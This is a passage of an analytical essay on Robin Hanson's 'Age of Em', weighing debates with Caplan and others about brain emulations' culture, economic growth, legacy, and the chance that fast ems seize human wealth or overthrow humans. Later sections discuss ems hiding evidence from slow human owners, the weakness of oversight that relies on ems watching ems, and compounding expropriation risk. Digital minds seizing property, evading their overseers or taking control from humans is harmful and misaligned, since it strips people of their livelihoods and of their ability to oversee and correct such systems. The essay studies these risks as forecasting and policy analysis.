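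Ems also wouldn't have to forget their founders. Hanson thinks they could afford to save archive copies of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. Fitch describes two legal systems from the book. In one, a court brings a law's author back from retirement to explain what the law means, as if an English court could ask one of the barons of 1215 to interpret Magna Carta. In the other, copies of a single judge hear every case.

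Competition would have the opposite effect. A company today has to teach its good habits to every recruit, and some of those habits get lost. An em firm could copy its entire best team, including the team's customs. As the firm displaced weaker rivals, that team's way of working could spread through an industry within a few subjective years.

Low wages would strengthen this selection. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that digital minds on subsistence wages could succumb to poverty, disease and war much as our ancestors did, so that cultures with costly habits would die out. A commenter asks whether a virtual world could easily prevent most of this, especially disease. It probably could, but it couldn't prevent poverty if an em couldn't pay for its hardware.

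Humans might prevent some of this competition. Hanson's *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* suggests that people who dislike letting capitalism control more of human life may still let it control the lives of AIs or ems. But he expects resistance from people who grow too fond of digital minds and might protect them from the market, and from people who fear digital minds and might force them to keep to human culture.

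Copying successful teams changes which customs are common, but it doesn't create new ones. It could leave em society with fewer customs to choose from, because a few hundred human originals would supply most of the labour. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop their own cultures quickly, but to an outsider the differences might seem as small as those between two branches of the same bank.

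Differences in speed would add variety by giving the era many separate histories. Hanson told Fitch that ems at very different speeds could not keep a shared culture. A slow em could speed up to visit a fast community and discover a new kind of music, but by the time its friends at home had tried it, the fast ems would have moved on. During a kilo-em's week, 19 years pass for a mega-em.

An em at the end of the era would probably find its beginning old-fashioned but easy to understand. The largest cultural break would come at the start, when a society of rich humans gave way to one of poor, hard-working ems. Hanson expects this change to bring back many values of farming societies, with more religion, hierarchy and respect for work.

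### The world outside the cities

In the book's chapter on humans, Hanson says the human world would look mostly as it did before ems, except for a limited number of changes that people or ems could make quickly. Ems would crowd into a few dense cities and leave most of the Earth to humans.

A reader could fairly ask how an economy could grow a thousandfold without anyone noticing. A commenter on *Caplan on Age of Em* puts the output of the world's cement industry at roughly two billion tonnes a year. The commenter estimates that if an industry that size doubled every month and made very thin solar cells, it could surround the Sun with them in about two years.

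Ten doublings would produce much less. Over ten months, an industry that started at the commenter's figure would make about 250 billion tonnes of material, or roughly 100 cubic kilometres. That is a solid slab 100 metres thick and 33 kilometres on each side. It could fit into a few large cities, though the quarries would be conspicuous.

Energy is a bigger problem for Hanson's picture. At today's efficiency, ten doublings of the economy would need energy equal to about a tenth of the sunlight reaching the Earth. If that energy came from nuclear or fossil fuels, the waste heat would have about ten times the warming influence of doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. The oceans would delay much of the warming until after a ten-month era had ended, but humans would then have to live with it. The human world would stay much the same only if ems used energy far more efficiently than we do.

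Anything that needs human agreement would also move at the pace of calendar time. Hanson writes that if most ems lived in a handful of cities, nations and cities would merge and only a few huge nations would matter. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan doubts that nations would merge, especially in an era that lasts only a couple of years. Hanson answers in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that most ems would live in a few nations because they lived in a few cities, so no nation would need to merge with another. Ems would have a thousand subjective years or more to negotiate a merger among themselves, but any human parliament involved would have only a couple of years and might barely have started.

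### What could outlast the era

Hanson thinks studying the em era would help us forecast what follows it. This is most plausible if the next society grows out of em firms, laws and computers. He expects this because he thinks AI built from scratch would be very unlikely to take over suddenly from one small place.

If growth sped up again, the era's physical products would soon make up little of the economy's wealth. If the next jump in growth were as large as the one from farming to industry, the economy would go from doubling every month to doubling about twice a day. After five days, everything the ems had built would be worth about a thousandth of the total wealth. This shows how even a large economy could leave little lasting legacy, although the extrapolation is even weaker than the one that gives the monthly doubling.

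Ownership could last longer, because growth alone doesn't shrink anyone's share of an economy. Someone who owned 1% of all companies would still own 1% after the economy doubled ten more times, as long as they reinvested their income and the new society honoured the claim. Laws could last too, since a firm that wants to keep its own property has some interest in keeping the courts that protect it.

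Government might be more durable among ems than among humans. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible, because they could run faster than their subjects and give sensitive jobs to short-lived copies of themselves. They also wouldn't have to die. A ruler still in power when engineers built the successor AI might be able to write their aims into it. But Hanson also thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate em politics, in which case no single ruler's aims would be likely to survive.

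The ems' most important legacy might be the design of the AI that replaced them. Fitch points out that ems would have millennia to prepare for the next destabilising technology, while humans would have two years. If that technology is dangerous, eight subjective centuries of extra work on it could greatly affect everything that comes later. The ems might also spend those centuries competing to build it first. Most of the decision-makers would be copies of a few hundred highly productive humans, whose values might differ from everyone else's.

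Even a brief era could also determine who controlled the future if humans treated ems badly. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson warns that humans who fear digital minds might in effect enslave them, and that this could end badly for humans once the slaves overthrew their masters.

The era would have little historical importance if the successor AI would have turned out much the same without it. Hanson's comparison with farmers suggests how this might happen. He told Fitch that industry pushed farmers to the margins, where they no longer have the best land or much status. If AI built from scratch did the same to ems, it might keep few of their customs and respect few of their claims. We can't tell from the era's length which outcome is more likely, because a successor that ignored ten subjective centuries of em law could just as easily ignore a hundred.

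### Caplan's compounding risk

For humans, the era could matter a great deal even if em culture hardly changed. Hanson says in *Caplan on Age of Em* that very little would happen to humans. Caplan finds this bizarre, because in Hanson's scenario humans become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight. He asks how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to their politics and religion. The era might end before some of these effects appeared, since a baby conceived in its first week would be born about a month before it ended. But losing nearly all paid work within a year or two would be one of the largest changes humans have ever gone through.

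Humans might also lose their wealth. At Econlib, Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing it. Because so many em generations fit into one human year, he puts the chance of a seizure at around 40% a year. The formula is

chance of at least one seizure = 1 − (1 − chance per generation)^(number of generations)

Caplan's figure of 40% requires about 100 generations in a calendar year. Ems running at 2,500 times human speed would have that many if a generation lasted 25 years. At Hanson's usual speed of 1,000 times human speed, a generation would have to last ten years. The table shows how the result changes with the length of a generation if the chance per generation stays at 0.5%.

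| Length of a generation for kilo-ems | Generations per calendar year | Chance of seizure within one year | Chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 25 years | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 50 years | 20 | 10% | 18% |
| 100 years | 10 | 5% | 10% |

Ems would replace each other mainly by retiring after long careers, so a generation of a century may fit them best. That seems to reduce the danger to 5% per calendar year, but partly because it keeps the risk per generation the same, even though a longer generation has more time in which to seize property. Subjective years are a safer measure. A chance of 0.5% per 25 subjective years means one seizure every 5,000 years on average, which would make em property law far more stable than any that humans have managed, so the estimate of 18% per calendar year looks too low.

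Bostrom and Shulman make a similar point about digital minds in general. If wars, revolutions and expropriations kept happening at their historical intervals, but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. With one upheaval every 250 subjective years, for example, a society of kilo-ems would have about four in a calendar year and 160 in 40 years. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that humans would need extremely stable peace and strong protection for their livelihoods.

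Some upheavals would still be limited by the speed of physical events. Hanson expects em wars to be cyberwars where possible, because physical wars would be so slow. If an army needed a week to cross a country, kilo-ems would experience the crossing as 19 years. Taking someone's shares could be much quicker, since a legislature of kilo-ems could debate it for 11 subjective months while the owners slept. Em speed therefore raises the risk of expropriation more clearly than the risk of extermination. Caplan moves from the first risk to the second when he says in the later reply that humans would likely be wiped out within a year. But losing their investments could be fatal for people who had no other income and could not earn wages.

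### Whether the risks are independent

The formula also assumes that each generation's restraint is independent of the last one's. That is doubtful, particularly if the same few hundred people fill most of the important jobs for the whole era. If a judge refuses to let a government confiscate human property, a fresh copy of that judge will probably refuse too.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that ems would never seize human wealth, and a 10% chance that they would do so with a probability of 5% in each generation. The risk in the first generation is still 0.5%. But the risk over 40 generations is only about 9%, half of what the formula gives, and it can never exceed 10% however long the era lasts. Uncertainty about what ems are like makes the total risk grow more slowly than it would if each generation carried an independent 0.5% risk.

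Caplan argues for the opposite adjustment. In a shorter assessment at Econlib, he predicts that ems would develop a separate identity and social network within a few generations, making violent group conflict more likely. If the risk rose steadily from 0.5% in the first generation to 1.5% in the fortieth, the total risk over the forty generations would be about 33%.

Ems might become less tempted to seize human wealth over the same period. Hanson expects humans to own a shrinking share of the economy, because they would choose worse investments than ems and spend more of their income. Although humans would lose influence as well as wealth, ems would have less to gain from taking what humans still owned, and doing so might damage everyone else's confidence in property just as much.

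After a public debate with Hanson, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%. With 40 generations in a year, that upper limit is about 0.9% per generation, nearly twice the figure Caplan chose for expropriation. Their estimates of the danger are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Caplan himself isn't very worried, because he expects employers to copy docile people. He makes the argument only to show what follows if ems are as human as Hanson believes.

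### Why ems might leave humans alone

Hanson compares humans in the em era with retirees today. We don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because we are fond of some of them and partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial institutions everyone else relies on. If ems kept their own savings in those institutions, they would have a similar reason to respect human property. Ems also expect to retire, so they too would fear a ruling that let the government rob people who no longer work.

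In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson describes presenting this comparison to about 70 retired people. Many thought that only empathy keeps the rest of us from killing retirees for their property. A commenter objects more persuasively that robots could easily tell who belonged to their own group, which would help them coordinate against humans. Young workers who robbed the old would set a rule that could later apply to them, whereas ems could set a rule that applied only to biological humans, which no em would ever become.

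So the protection would be stronger if human and em wealth were hard to separate. Hanson recommends mixing human and em institutions, and says in the talk that a smooth transition would be in humans' interest. If large parts of the world tried to stop ems from existing, the ems who came to exist anyway might feel little gratitude.

Hanson calls peaceful retirement "a reasonable hope" and says he can offer few guarantees. Caplan replies that this doesn't explain what is wrong with the compounding argument. Shared institutions could make the risk per generation much smaller than 0.5%, though it would still compound. To keep the total below 1% over 40 generations, they would have to reduce the risk per generation to about 0.025%, or one in 4,000. Nobody has shown that a legal system can be that reliable for a thousand years.

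### Too slow to respond

If ems turned against humans, humans would have very little time to respond. Ems would experience 250 years between a company's quarterly reports to shareholders and five centuries during a six-month lawsuit. Voters who elected a government just before the era began would probably not elect another until well after it ended.

Caplan argues in *Hanson's Predictions* that chief executives don't follow every detail of their companies either, yet they remain in charge. But a chief executive can dismiss someone the day after hearing of a problem, while a human owner who waited a day to act would give a kilo-em manager 2.7 years to hide the evidence. Humans could hire fast ems to watch the manager, and other ems to watch those ems, but they would then be relying on ems to enforce the rules against their own kind.

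Humans would therefore have to do most of their preparation before the era started. Fitch suggests writing obligations to humans into the contracts under which ems are created, such as a promise to leave the Earth after a year and a half. Hanson answers, "Yeah, that's just not going to work." He compares people who want to protect their human descendants to farmers who worried about their children's place in an industrial world. The farmers could have sent their children to the city to learn industry, and he thinks we could likewise want our children to become ems.

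That comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because cities needed millions of farmers' children, whereas copies of a few hundred people would do most em work. The earliest scans would probably also destroy the original brain. Most parents would have no realistic way to give their children a large part in the new economy, even if they were willing to regard ems as their descendants.

Ems who had retired to slow hardware would be in a worse position than humans. Hanson notes that instability in em civilisation would limit their expected lifespans, even though they were immortal in principle. If dangerous upheavals happen at a constant average rate in the subjective time of typical ems, then

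average subjective time until an upheaval = average gap between upheavals × (own speed ÷ typical speed)

If the gap lasts 5,000 years for emulations running at a typical speed of 1,000 times human speed, a human would experience it as five years on average. A retired emulation running at a thousandth of human speed would experience it as less than two days.

Retirees would also have difficulty checking on whoever was running them. In the talk, Hanson says that a retirement home might break its promises to ems, as some do to people now, and that someone who wasn't watching closely might not know. A retiree who checked once every subjective hour would do so every six calendar weeks, which is about 114 subjective years for the kilo-ems in charge of the hardware. A retiree who slept for eight subjective hours from the start of a ten-month era would miss all of it.
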